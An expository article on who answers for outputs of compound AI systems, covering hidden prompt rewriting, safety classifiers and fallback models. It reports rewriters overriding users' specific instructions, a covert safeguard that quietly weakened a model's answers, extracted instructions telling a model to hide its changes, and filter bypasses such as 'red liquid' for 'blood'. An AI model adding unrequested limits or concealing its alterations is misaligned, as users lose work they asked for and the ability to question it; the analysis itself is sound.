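# Who answers for an AI system's output when one model explains it and another produces it

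## How one component comes to explain what another did

A compound system is an AI product in which several models, tools or filters together produce one output. Users usually see one assistant with one name, but a language model may interpret the request, a search tool may fetch facts, a second model may draw a picture or write code, and a filter may block the result before the user sees it. Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) popularized the term in *The shift from models to compound AI systems* and argued that the best AI results increasingly came from such systems.

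Many of these products also explain their own work, through a plan beforehand, reasons given along the way and a report at the end. Often a different component writes the explanation from the one that did the work, and it may have had little information about how the work was done. This matters to anyone who relies on the explanation to correct a mistake, find a faulty part or learn which company is answerable to them.

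### One request, from prompt to picture

In an example from OpenAI's developer guide, a chat model, GPT-6 Astra, receives a request for a picture of a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf". The chat model acts as a prompt rewriter, a language model that changes or expands a user's request before an image generator receives it. It then passes the new text to a separate image model, GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst. The guide's sample rewrite puts the scarf on the otter, describes both animals as cute and friendly, and asks for a warm and heartwarming style. The user had not clearly specified which animal had the scarf and had not requested a style.

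Filters stand along the way. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which covers the ChatGPT product that runs on the same image model, describes three points at which a gate can act. (A gate is a classifier that lets a request or output through, blocks it or sends it to another model.) Put together, the two documents give a chain like this:

| Component | Receives | Produces | Has no access to |
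|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model as prompt rewriter | The user's words and the conversation so far | A new prompt | The picture, which does not exist yet |
| Policy check | The request | A pass or a refusal | The picture |
| Input monitor | Text and images bound for the image model | A pass or a block | The picture |
| Image model | The new prompt and any input images | The picture | The chat model's grounds for its wording |
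| Output monitor | The finished picture | A pass or a block | The computation that led to the picture |

The last column is inferred from the order of the steps and the fact that the models are separate. The card also leaves open whether the policy check runs on the user's own words or on the rewrite, which would matter a good deal to someone whose harmless request was refused.

Suppose the user sees the picture and asks why the otter has the scarf. The chat model replies because it handles the conversation. If the software has kept the rewritten prompt in the conversation, the reply can cite it, which would be informative. But if the scarf ended up on the cat, against the prompt, the chat model can still write a fluent explanation even though nothing it received contains the actual reason.

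The executing model is the component whose computation directly produced the output or action in question, and the explaining model is the component that wrote the plan, reasons, summary or report a person reads. These labels depend on what needs explaining. The image model is the executing model for the picture, but if the output monitor blocks the picture, the monitor is the executing model for the block. The executing model is not always the source of the feature that puzzles the user. In OpenAI's sample, the image model paints the scarf, but the rewrite had already specified who wears it.

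This arrangement is common. *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the successor to the models above, reports usage of 4 billion images a week across ChatGPT, the company's coding product Codex and its programming interface. That total may include images made without a chat model, since developers can also call an image model directly.

### Before the action, after it, or outside it

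An explaining model's place in the chain limits what it can report. Prompt rewriters and planners both come before the action. Planners state steps for another component, such as a tool or a robot controller, to carry out. A person reads text from either one as an account of the action, while the executing component takes it as input. A rewritten prompt is therefore excellent evidence of the instruction but much weaker evidence of what the image model did with it. The process before the action can also be long. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking" mode that adds reasoning, live web search and other tools to image generation. This gives a reader more text to go on, but also more places where the decisive choice could have been made.

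Report writers and summarisers run after the action. They receive the outcome only if the surrounding software passes it to them, and their information about the process is limited to what inputs, outputs and logs record. *Towards LLM-generated explanations for Component-based Knowledge Graph Question Answering Systems* (2025) studies an unusually simple case, in which a language model explains each component of a question-answering system from that component's input and output data. The paper concludes that experts can follow the system step by step this way. It also found that some explanations miscounted or mismatched the output data, and that switching between GPT models brought no clear improvement. The explaining model made these mistakes even though it had the data in its input. It is harder still to explain what happened inside a component, since two quite different computations can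 turn the same input into the same output.

In the remaining arrangement, the explaining model has no part in the decision. In August 2025 the social network X suspended and then restored the account of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. When users asked Grok why it had been suspended, its answers ranged from technical bugs to X's policy on hateful conduct to wrong answers that users had flagged, according to Dawn's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims*. Other replies tied the suspension to its statements about genocide in Gaza. Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said Grok did not know the reason. X gave no official explanation, as RTHK's *AI chatbot Grok left smarting by Gaza 'genocide' row* (2025) noted, so the public could not check Musk's version either. A chat model in this position has roughly the same information as any outsider,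 such as published rules, news reports and other people's guesses. This is also true of a model that has to explain why a separate gate blocked a picture, unless the gate sends it the reason.

An explanation from the component that executed a task may not help on its own. *Is Explanation the Real Key Factor for Innovation?* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a cash machine in which one software agent takes the amount the customer types and another, the parser, converts the characters into a number. When the customer types "one hundred" in words, the conversion fails, and the parser can report only that it found a letter at the first position in the string. The report is correct but no use for recovery, because the parser has no information about where the string came from or what it was for. The agent that dealt with the customer has that context, so it can use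 the parser's report to work out that it should ask for the amount again.

In *Accountability Layers*, Gilpin (2023) draws the matching distinction between an internal explanation, which covers one subsystem, and a system-wide explanation, a mostly causal chain of reasons that the subsystems jointly supply. Gilpin's design produces the system-wide explanation by having the subsystems communicate in a common symbolic language. The image chain has no obvious counterpart to this language, since the documented exchange between its chat model and its image model consists of prompts and pictures, which don't give reasons for what the image model did.

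### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can convince its reader and still misdescribe what happened. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that produced the model's output. For a compound system, the definition of faithfulness needs only a slight extension, so that a faithful explanation reports what determined the output, wherever in the chain that happened.

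One of their examples is a separate text generator that has learned from human-written explanations and comments on another model's decisions. They write that plausibility dominates in this design and nothing guarantees faithfulness. They also describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because it carries legal weight and nothing in it shows that it is wrong.

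Readers cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning. If they could, they would not need the explanation, so their ratings measure only how plausible it seems. Better decisions by users don't show that an explanation is accurate either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

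Researchers can test whether an explanation is faithful by intervening on the system. In an erasure test, they delete the parts of the input that the explanation names as important and check whether the decision changes; deleting the parts it names as unimportant should change nothing. In the otter example, a researcher would delete the sentence about the scarf from the rewritten prompt and generate the image again several times, since image models vary from run to run. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states the requirement behind such tests, which is that a check on an explanation must be able to refute it. The paper cites an earlier finding that some explanation methods give the same result even after researchers randomise the model's weights, which means they explain nothing about that model. Researchers could apply a similar test to compound systems.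 If the chat model's reasons would read the same whichever image model had drawn the picture, they carry no information about the image model.

Some older tests transfer less well to compound systems. Jacovi and Goldberg found that part of the literature assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This assumption easily fails in compound systems. For example, one system may put the scarf on the otter when it rewrites the prompt, while another passes the original wording to the image model, which resolves the ambiguity. The two systems may produce matching pictures even though the correct explanations differ.

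Strict faithfulness is too much to ask of an explanation. An explanation is shorter than the process it describes, so it loses information, and a critic can always find an input on which it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want a graded measure, under which an explanation may be faithful enough for one task or range of inputs but not for another. Faithfulness is especially hard for language models. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argued that their training pushes their explanations towards what sounds right, and that most evaluations of those explanations rewarded the same quality.

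### Giving an explanation and being accountable

Even a perfectly faithful explanation of a result does not establish who has to answer for it. The most useful definition of that duty comes from public administration. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which might be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a superior, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face formal consequences, such as a fine, or informal ones, such as a ruined reputation. Bovens insists on the possibility of consequences because without it the actor is only providing information. Transparency also falls short of accountability, because publishing a document need not require anyone to answer to a particular forum.

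The chat model in the otter example meets very little of this. It explains what happened, and the user can question it. But it is describing another component's conduct, it has no obligation to the user, and an adverse judgement would not bring it anything like a fine or a lost reputation. The company that put the chain together can have an obligation to the user, and an adverse judgement can lead to a fine or damage its reputation.

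Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, reports the view of the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders that an AI system, though not morally responsible, can itself be accountable, since people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. Modification may well prevent a repeat, but it is a weak consequence in Bovens's sense because someone has to decide on it and carry it out, and the user would naturally direct questions to them. In a compound system, people may also modify the wrong part. For example, retraining the chat model to apologise better does not change the image model.

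Lechterman also cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's point that people can be accountable for what their subordinates, pets or machines cause. A company therefore cannot meet its duty to answer for an output merely by showing which model failed.

Baldoni and colleagues use "accountability" in an engineering sense, for software agents that owe each other reports. An agent that gives an account must have control over the process and awareness of the situation. It can meet the control condition by getting the necessary information from other agents that owe it reports. An explaining model could thus become a much better source if the other components had to report to it. The duty to answer for the outcome would still rest with people and organisations, namely the provider (the company that supplies a model or system), the deployer (the one that puts it to use), or both.

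### Four questions and the evidence for each

A user who gets an unwanted picture, or no picture, may be asking why that happened, which component caused it, who must answer for it, or how anyone can check the reply.

Explaining why a system produced an output requires an explanation that is faithful to the process behind it. Product documentation describes what a company says the chain of components contains, but not what ran on a given occasion. Incidents such as Grok's suspension show that a kind of failure occurs, but not how often. Controlled experiments reveal more, because a researcher can alter a plan and see whether the action changes, or compare a model's account of its own behaviour with an outside model's account of it. The results may not hold for other models or tasks, and products change quickly.

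Finding the component that caused an outcome requires a record of the intermediate steps and a rule for what counts as a cause. When the outcome is a failure, researchers call this failure attribution. Causal theory supplies candidate rules, and benchmarks measure how often a method picks the right component when the answer is already known. Published statistics seldom help with a single case. For example, OpenAI's card for Images 2.5 reports that, on prompts meant to provoke forbidden images, the system with Sunburst blocked 21.9%. That figure combines the results of all the gates, so it doesn't show which gate acted or why a particular request failed.

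Statutes, court rulings and ethical argument determine who must answer for an AI system's output. Evidence about what caused the output is relevant but does not settle the question, because the law can place a duty on a company even when its own component worked as intended.

Checking an explanation starts with the execution log, the record of calls, inputs and results that the surrounding software writes without the model's involvement. Studies of real work logs compare agents' reports with these records and can show how often, and in what direction, the reports differ from them. Technical verification can establish that nobody has altered a log, or that a particular model ran. Neither method can show why a component produced its output. A complete and authentic log of the otter request would contain both prompts, the result of every gate and the finished picture, but it would not show why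 the image model drew what it did.

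## Prompt rewriters and image generators: what products disclose and what tests found

Much of the public evidence about prompt rewriting concerns DALL·E 3, the image model that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in October 2023. Microsoft retired the model from its Azure cloud service on March 4, 2026, and OpenAI retired it on May 12. Current products still put a language model in front of the image model, but with some access routes, they disclose less about what the language model does.

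### What GPT-4 changed on the way to DALL·E 3

In ChatGPT, the language model GPT-4 replied to the user and wrote the prompt that DALL·E 3 received. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the company tuned GPT-4 to expand vague requests by "filling in interesting details to generate a more compelling image". In the same step, GPT-4 enforced OpenAI's rules by removing the names of public figures, describing branded objects in generic terms and specifying the attributes of people whose appearance the user had left open. In one example, a request for Kim Jong-un playing the ukulele on a beach in Hawaii became a request for "a political leader" doing the same.

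A user who asks why the man on the beach is a stranger needs to be told about the rule behind that change. An unexpected yacht may be there because GPT-4 added detail to a short request. The user can't tell from the picture alone which kind of change they are looking at.

By default, DALL·E 3 tended to draw people who looked white, female and young, so OpenAI had GPT-4 rewrite prompts to include more varied descriptions of people. OpenAI scored several versions of this step against its own idea of good behaviour, and the scores are useful only for comparing those versions. GPT-4 scored 60.8 with its original instructions and 64.0 with tuned ones, while a second rewriting pass by GPT-4 raised the score to 75.3. OpenAI launched the 64.0 version after weighing performance against speed and user experience. Speed therefore helped determine how DALL·E 3 portrayed people, and nobody could learn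 this from reading a prompt.

OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting could change a prompt's meaning and introduce biases. One rewrite for a scene about tiny potato kings put a middle-aged Filipino man and a freckled young white woman among the potato citizens. In another example, the prompt described an elderly gentleman reading a newspaper in a park. Adding the word "Japanese" changed both the man's ethnicity and the blurred scenery behind him. Someone comparing the two prompts could explain the change in the man, but the new scenery came from the image model.

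### Where the rewrite is visible

Developers who used DALL·E 3 through an API received the rewritten prompt along with the image, in a field called revised_prompt. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, the documentation for the Azure version, says that developers could not turn off or customise the rewriting. Each developer had to decide whether to show the rewritten prompt to their users.

The software developer Simon Willison found that users of ChatGPT itself could see the rewritten prompts by clicking on an image. But in *Now add a walrus*, Willison (2023) also reproduced instructions that users had extracted from ChatGPT and that OpenAI had not officially published. These required the model to "silently modify" descriptions of specific people, even if the user had asked it to leave the prompt alone. A further message, sent with the finished images, instructed the model in capital letters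 not to list the prompts in its reply. Models can invent such instructions, but Willison extracted the same text independently and thought it very unlikely that the model had made it up.

Grok seems to have had no inside information about its suspension when it replied to users, whereas ChatGPT had the rewritten prompt and was instructed not to recite it. A chatbot can therefore give a poor explanation because it lacks the information or because it was told to withhold it, and the user would have trouble telling which.

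According to OpenAI's documentation, the current image tool, which supplied the cat-and-otter example, still returns its rewrite in the `revised_prompt` field. GPT image models do not return this field when developers call them directly, according to OpenAI's *Images* reference page. The prompt may not be rewritten in that case, or it may be rewritten without the developer seeing the result.

The newest models add another step that is hard to inspect. GPT-Image-2.6 has a "complexity" setting, which controls how much the image model plans before rendering. The setting defaults to high, though OpenAI warns developers that higher complexity can introduce unwanted changes. The reference page lists no response field for the plan. A developer may thus have the full rewritten prompt but not the text, if any, in which the image model planned the layout.

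### One request and the answer to "why does it look like this?"

Microsoft's documentation gives a complete example of a rewrite, starting from the request "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline". The rewritten prompt added a setting sun with "warm hues", a prominent Space Needle, scattered high-rises, green parks, the blue water of Puget Sound and snow-covered Mount Rainier in the distance. Microsoft shows the resulting picture beside one made without rewriting, and says the rewritten version has richer colours and more architectural detail.

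The rest of this example is invented. Suppose a chat product made the picture and kept both prompts in the conversation, and a user then asked, "Why does it look like this?" The chat model replies that it added a sunset for warmth, that the Space Needle is prominent because the prompt asked for it, and that Mount Rainier is pale so that it recedes into the distance. All three explanations sound reasonable, but there is much stronger evidence for some than for others.

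| Statement in or behind the reply | Could the chat model know it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt asked for a setting sun | Yes | The rewritten prompt contains it |
| The user did not ask for one | Yes | The original request is also in the conversation |
| The sunset's purpose was warmth | Partly | The prompt mentions warm hues but gives no reason for them |
| Mount Rainier is pale | Only if the software passes the picture back | The prompt does not mention paleness |
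| It is pale so that it recedes | No, this is a guess | Nothing records why the image model chose the colour |
| The Space Needle is there because of the rewrite | No, this is a guess | The word "Seattle" might have been enough |

The last row is easy to get wrong because the rewritten prompt does ask for the Space Needle, but an image model that has learned from many pictures of Seattle might draw the tower without being asked. An erasure test on the tower would show whether it does. Microsoft's two pictures aren't enough to tell, because Microsoft presents them as illustrations and both the rewriting and the drawing vary from run to run.

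If the software passes on more data, the model explaining an image can report some facts about how it was made instead of guessing. Willison once asked ChatGPT for an image's seed, the number that fixes the random starting point of the drawing process. ChatGPT gave a ten-digit number, and a new request with that number and a slightly altered prompt produced a close match to the earlier picture. ChatGPT could report the seed because the software supplied it in the data attached to each image, where the extracted instructions told ChatGPT to find it.

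### How much the rewrite determines

In *Pixel is All You Need*, Chu, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran the kind of erasure test the Seattle example needs, but on a narrower task. They gave image models a picture of a card with a printed question and an empty answer box, along with a fixed instruction to complete the task. The questions included sums, facts such as capital cities, and strings of characters to copy.

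Alibaba's programming interface lets developers turn rewriting on and off, so the researchers could change that one setting and keep the card, the instruction and the seed the same. Qwen-Image-2.0-Pro's accuracy was 0% with rewriting off and 91.7% with it on. Scores for the separate tasks move in steps of ten percentage points, which suggests that each task had only about ten questions, but the gap is too wide for the exact number to matter.

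The researchers then took open models whose rewritten prompts they could edit and deleted only the answer from each prompt. The score of every model they tested this way dropped to about 0%. The rewriter had been solving the problems, and the image model had been writing down the solutions. It would therefore be correct to trace the answer to the rewritten prompt rather than credit the image model with doing the arithmetic.

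Information can also reach an image model without affecting the picture. In Qwen-Image-2.1, a text component reads the question and passes its internal state to the component that draws. Chu and colleagues decoded that state for 150 factual questions, and for 140 of them the beginning of the right answer was among the ten most probable continuations. The drawing component wrote none of those answers. A chat model can therefore be right about what the image model received and still be wrong that this explains the picture.

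Results were weaker for copying random strings than for most other tasks. Even with rewriting on, Qwen-Image-2.0-Pro reproduced only 60% of the strings, and another Alibaba model, Wan2.6-Image, reproduced 30%. Either the rewriter or the image model could have garbled the strings, and which one did can't be determined from the accuracy figures. The experiment also tested only written answers. Colour, style and composition may depend much more on the image model, as the scenery behind the Japanese gentleman did.

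GPT-Image-2.5 and Google's current image models don't allow this kind of comparison. Chu and colleagues report that they could not disable the language model in these systems and that it always runs. They base this partly on the companies' documentation, so for the most widely used products, outsiders have to rely on the provider's description of a step they cannot remove.

### The cost of rewriting in the Berkeley experiment

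*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of these tests of hidden rewriting, which measured its effect on people who knew exactly what picture they wanted. The researchers recruited participants online in December 2023 and analysed the results of 1,893 of them. (The Decoder's article on an earlier version, *ChatGPT's automatic prompt rewriting reduces DALL-E 3's performance, study finds*, gives the figure as 1,891.) The experiment is often associated with the University of California, Berkeley, where one of the lead researchers worked.

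Each participant saw one of 15 target images and had 25 minutes to reproduce it, with at least ten attempts. The researchers randomly assigned people to DALL·E 2, to DALL·E 3 with GPT-4's usual rewriting, or to DALL·E 3 with a hidden instruction to leave the prompt unchanged. Participants did not know which system they had or that it might rewrite their prompts. Each received $4 for taking part, and the top 20% of scorers received an $8 bonus.

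The researchers scored each prompt by generating ten images from it and comparing each with the target. They used CLIP, a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers, and calculated the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is higher when the images are more alike. DALL·E 3 without the usual rewriting beat DALL·E 2 by 0.0164. With rewriting, the lead was 0.0069, about 58% smaller (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%).

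The 58% is a share of the improvement from one model to the next, not a 58% drop in picture quality. The whole improvement was about 0.19 standard deviations, and people with rewriting still did better than people with DALL·E 2.

The researchers also ran DALL·E 2 users' prompts through DALL·E 3, again without the usual rewriting, and they scored 0.0084 higher than on DALL·E 2. Prompts by people who had never seen DALL·E 3's output therefore did at least as well on it as prompts by people who had practised on it while GPT-4 rewrote their prompts (0.0069). The difference between the two figures is too small to support a conclusion, but rewriting appears to have cancelled most of what users could gain from learning how the model responds.

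Jahani and colleagues read the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added extraneous details or subtly changed the meaning. This could interfere with learning, because a participant who changed one word and got a different picture could not tell whether the new word, a different rewrite by GPT-4 or chance had made the difference.

The task penalized rewriting because any detail that isn't in the target image counts as an error. Someone who wants a nice birthday card might welcome the same additions. In the comparison group, GPT-4 sometimes rewrote prompts despite the instruction to leave them alone, so if rewriting hurts on this task, the experiment would understate the harm. The experiment also covers only one pair of image models and one rewriter from 2023, so the 58% shouldn't be applied to current products.

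### More diversity, and some lost instructions

Rewriting looks better when the user's prompt leaves many details unspecified. In *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, Peinl (2025) had four language models rewrite 41 prompts for three image generators, which ran without rewriters of their own. Most of the prompts were short, such as "a happy couple" or the name of an occupation. Each language model could write four versions of a prompt, and Peinl compared the four resulting images with four generated from the original wording.

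For prompts about jobs, the unmodified Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced people of colour 25.4% of the time. When a language model rewrote the prompts, the figure rose to between 47.5% and 56.9%, depending on the model. The share of women rose from 39.0% to between 44.1% and 49.1%. With the same image generator, rewriting with Claude removed every case in which all the people in a set of images had the stereotypical gender for the job, while rewriting with Llama left seven such cases.

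More diverse images aren't always more accurate. Peinl points out that women make up less than 3% of professional firefighters in Germany, so even one woman in four images overstates their share. Whether that is a fault depends on the picture's purpose, which the rewriter can't determine from a two-word request.

Peinl also tried five long, specific prompts from a website where people share AI images. The language models often overrode what the user had written. They objected to a soldier having a gun and to the copyrighted character Doctor Strange, and one turned the soldier into four female soldiers. Peinl notes that users would blame the image generator for failing to follow instructions, although it would have followed the rewritten prompt quite well. Five prompts are too few to estimate how often this happens, and Peinl judged the departures by eye without asking the people who wrote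 the prompts.

In one case, ChatGPT rewrote a request for a pope into one for a female pope, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew a Black pope instead. A chat model explaining this picture from its own prompt would have described a woman who isn't there. Peinl suspects that the image model was responding to another phrase in the rewrite, about blending cultural influences. If so, the image model isn't solely to blame, because ChatGPT wrote that phrase.

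Taken together with the Berkeley result, this suggests that a rewriter should do more when a request is vague and interfere little when it is specific. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) follows this idea. It criticises rewriters that add long or invented details, and distinguishes an enhancer, which changes every prompt, from a translator, which steps in only when the user's intent is unclear. It claims that under this principle rewriting "can only help and never hurt", but that holds only if the rewriter recognises which requests are unclear. *Maestro* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that it always will, since its language model sometimes judged a fantastical request to be illogical and proposed a "fix" that departed from what the user wanted.

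### Gemini's historical figures

The best-known failure of this kind came in February 2024, when images from Google's Gemini chatbot spread on social media, including Black German soldiers of the Second World War and Asian founding fathers of the United States. Google's chief called the result unacceptable, according to a Telegraph report that Peinl cites. Peinl treats the episode as diversity-driven modification that went too far.

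Users saw only their request and the picture, so they could not tell whether a rewriter had added the extra diversity to the prompt, as GPT-4 did for DALL·E 3, or the image model's training had favoured it. The source matters because a company can correct a rewriter by editing its instructions but may have to retrain an image model.

Peinl included five prompts of this type in the experiment to see whether ordinary language models would make the same mistake. They mostly kept to the historical facts, with exceptions such as Mistral, which specified female kings of England in three of four versions. These results make the error look avoidable, but they don't show what went wrong at Google.

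### Reasons to hide the rewrite, and objections

Companies have good reasons to rewrite prompts. *PEvolve* (2026) notes that users' requests are often short, while image generators are sensitive to wording and detail. In *GPT-4o's images and lessons from native input-output multimodality* (2025), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes that rewriting helped DALL·E's pictures do better when people ranked them by preference. Microsoft also gives safety as a reason, as its rewriter steered prompts away from public figures, trademarked characters and violent or sexual content. Peinl's study also found that rewriting increased diversity.

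But most of these arguments for rewriting prompts would apply just as well if users could see the rewritten prompt. The arguments for hiding it are weaker. Peinl suspects that most users wouldn't want to read a language model's analysis of the biases in their request, because they would feel like a pupil being reprimanded. A company may also worry that visible rules are easier to get around. That worry has some basis, since OpenAI's testers found that people could ask DALL·E 3 for "red liquid" in place of "blood", but the testers discovered this without seeing the rules.

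Critics call hidden prompt rewriting "shadow prompting". They mainly object that the system attributes to users a request they did not make, then gives them a picture they cannot properly question. The Berkeley experiment supports part of this, since people who didn't know about the rewriting could not correct it. Users may also mistake a company's choice about how to portray people for the image model's own tendency.

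Hidden rewriting also makes faults harder for the company to find. Lambert gives the example of a system that draws an elephant when the user asked for none, and writes that the gap between rewriter and generator made such problems "much messier to pin down". The rewriter may have dropped the word "no", or the image model may have ignored it, and dividing responsibility between them takes a method as well as a log. Lambert expected this to become easier once a single model did both jobs. OpenAI moved in that direction in March 2025 with image generation that its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) described as embedded "deep in the architecture" of GPT-4o. OpenAI's current tool splits the two jobs between models again.

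Rewriting can also be visible to the user. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tested a system that lists the requirements it has inferred from a request and lets the user edit them before it generates anything. Participants commented favourably on this, and one called it "innovative and smart" to see and change the filters in advance, though such comments are weaker evidence than a measured improvement in the pictures. The list does let users remove unwanted additions, such as the Filipino man among the potatoes, before the system generates an image.

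## Safety gates, fallback models and reasoning summaries in deployed products

In the image chain, a gate lets a picture through or blocks it. Some chat products can instead pass a blocked request to a fallback, a different and usually less capable model that answers in the same conversation. A well-documented example is Claude Fable 5, which the AI company Anthropic released on June 9, 2026. Vetted partners can use the same underlying model, with some of the gates removed, under the name Claude Mythos 5. The answer a Fable user gets therefore depends a good deal on components other than Fable.

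### What happens when a gate stops a request

Suppose a user of the Claude app attaches a long PDF and asks Fable to summarise it. Classifiers, smaller AI systems separate from Fable, check every request. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, they cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results, stored memory and material from connected services. A few pages on toxicology in the middle of the PDF can therefore trigger a block, even if the user typed nothing about the subject.

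When a classifier fires, the software usually runs the same request again on a model from Anthropic's Opus line. The subject of the request determines which one:

| What the classifier detected | Model that takes over from Fable |
|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity, such as building malware | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Biology or chemistry that could serve good or harmful ends | Claude Opus 5 |
| Certain work on developing frontier language models | Claude Opus 5 |
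| An attempt to extract the model's hidden reasoning | None |

The user sees a notice that the model has switched, and the new answer is labeled with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back, which may trigger the gate again because the original request is still in the conversation. Users can also turn off automatic switching, so that a block pauses the conversation instead.

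The user learns from the notice that a safety gate acted and which model answered, which is more than ChatGPT disclosed about its rewritten prompts without being asked. But as Anthropic describes it, the notice explains the switch without identifying the passage that caused it, so the user with the PDF can't tell whether the file or the question was responsible.

Companies that build their own products on Claude get a more detailed record, but refused requests switch automatically to a fallback model only if the company sets this up. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a refusal includes a category, such as "cyber" or "bio", and a short explanation. Both fields are empty if the refusal fits no named category. When a fallback model answers, the response includes its name and a marker showing which model declined and in what category. The developer decides how much of this to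 show users.

A developer who counts only fallback markers can miss some of the fallback model's answers. For about an hour after a fallback, the API (the interface through which developers' software calls the model) may send later requests in that conversation straight to the fallback model. These answers have no marker because no model declined anything on that turn, but the model's name and the usage data are still correct.

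A gate can also fire in the middle of an answer. If the text is streaming to the screen, the fallback model continues from where Fable stopped, so two models produce the finished answer. The fallback model receives Fable's text without the reasoning behind it. If the user asks why the answer opened the way it did, the model that replies can read the opening but not that reasoning.

### How often requests fall back

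At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The rate depends on the work, so a particular user can't infer much from this average. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports a test with five attempts at each of 89 coding tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1. Fable triggered a safeguard in 20.9% of the attempts, and Opus 4.8 did the remaining work in those attempts.

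Fable 5 scored 84.3% on that test, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. The Fable 5 figure is thus the joint score of two models. It understates the underlying model's ability, but it is the right figure for someone choosing a product for this kind of work.

Many of the stopped requests were harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic sets its classifiers to flag some requests that are probably benign, as a safety margin, and made that margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. On June 12, the US government had placed export controls on the model after Amazon researchers found a way around its safeguards, and Anthropic had suspended access for everyone. *Redeploying Fable 5* also introduced a stricter cybersecurity classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

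The engineer Addy Osmani collected some of the odder results, including a switch to Opus after the question "what's your favorite lobe-finned fish?" Osmani thought the question was treated as biology because it mentioned a fish. That is quite likely, because Anthropic launched Fable with almost all biology queries blocked, but it is still a user's guess about what triggered the classifier.

Anthropic made the biology gate much narrower in August. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company rewrote the rules the classifier learns from, retrained it and cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. Questions about symptoms or lab results now mostly stay with Fable. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so Anthropic advised against using Fable for professional biology research.

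The 85% applies only to biology. Anthropic didn't say what share of all fallbacks involved biology, so the new overall rate can't be calculated from the old one. Because of the change, any explanation of a switch also depends on when the question was asked. The same health question could have gone to Opus in July and stayed with Fable in September.

Outsiders have no good way to check how often the gates are wrong. By September 2026 Anthropic was charging developers for requests that its biology, frontier-development and reasoning-extraction gates stopped before any output. Its stated reason was that false positives were rarest at those gates, but the documentation gives no false-positive rate for any of them.

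### The hidden safeguard of June 2026

At launch, one of Fable 5's safeguards gave users no notice. It targeted the development of frontier language models, the most advanced systems of the kind Anthropic builds. Anthropic has since edited the system card, but Willison (2026) preserved the original passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. The passage's examples of affected work were pipelines for a model's initial training, infrastructure for spreading training over many machines, and the design of chips for machine learning. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

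Fable answered these requests itself instead of passing them to another model, but the safeguard made it less effective. The card named three ways the safeguard could do this. It could modify the prompt, much as a prompt rewriter does. It could apply steering vectors, sets of numbers that shift a model's internal activity in a chosen direction. Or it could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour by training a small number of weights.

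Some news coverage confused these details. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that Fable quietly rerouted requests to a lesser model, which combines the secrecy of the first design with the rerouting of the design that replaced it. Other accounts described the target as AI research in general, but the revised Anthropic card says the classifiers narrowly target frontier development and should not affect the vast majority of AI research.

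Anthropic added the safeguard because it was concerned about speeding up AI development, and especially about helping other companies build powerful systems without adequate protections. In a statement that Willison reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), the company argued that it hid the safeguard because people can probe a visible one, which therefore has to be robust and takes longer to build. It said a hidden safeguard could be ready sooner and be narrower, with very few false positives.

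Anthropic reversed the decision a day after launch. It apologised, called the decision "the wrong tradeoff" and said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as requests flagged for cybersecurity and biology already did. It revised the system card on June 11. The current card mentions the old design only in its list of changes and in a section on the model's welfare. According to that section, early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model, but Anthropic found no increase in apparent distress with the version it launched. A user who wants to know what might have shaped an answer on June 9 has to look for an older copy of the documentation.

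The main objection, Goldman (2026) reported in the Fortune article *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, was that users could receive a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it. Lambert, who had written about how hard it is to trace faults in image chains, called it "appalling" to lose access to a leading model in this way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, thought the "secret sabotage" would strengthen the argument that AI companies use safety as a cover for monopoly.

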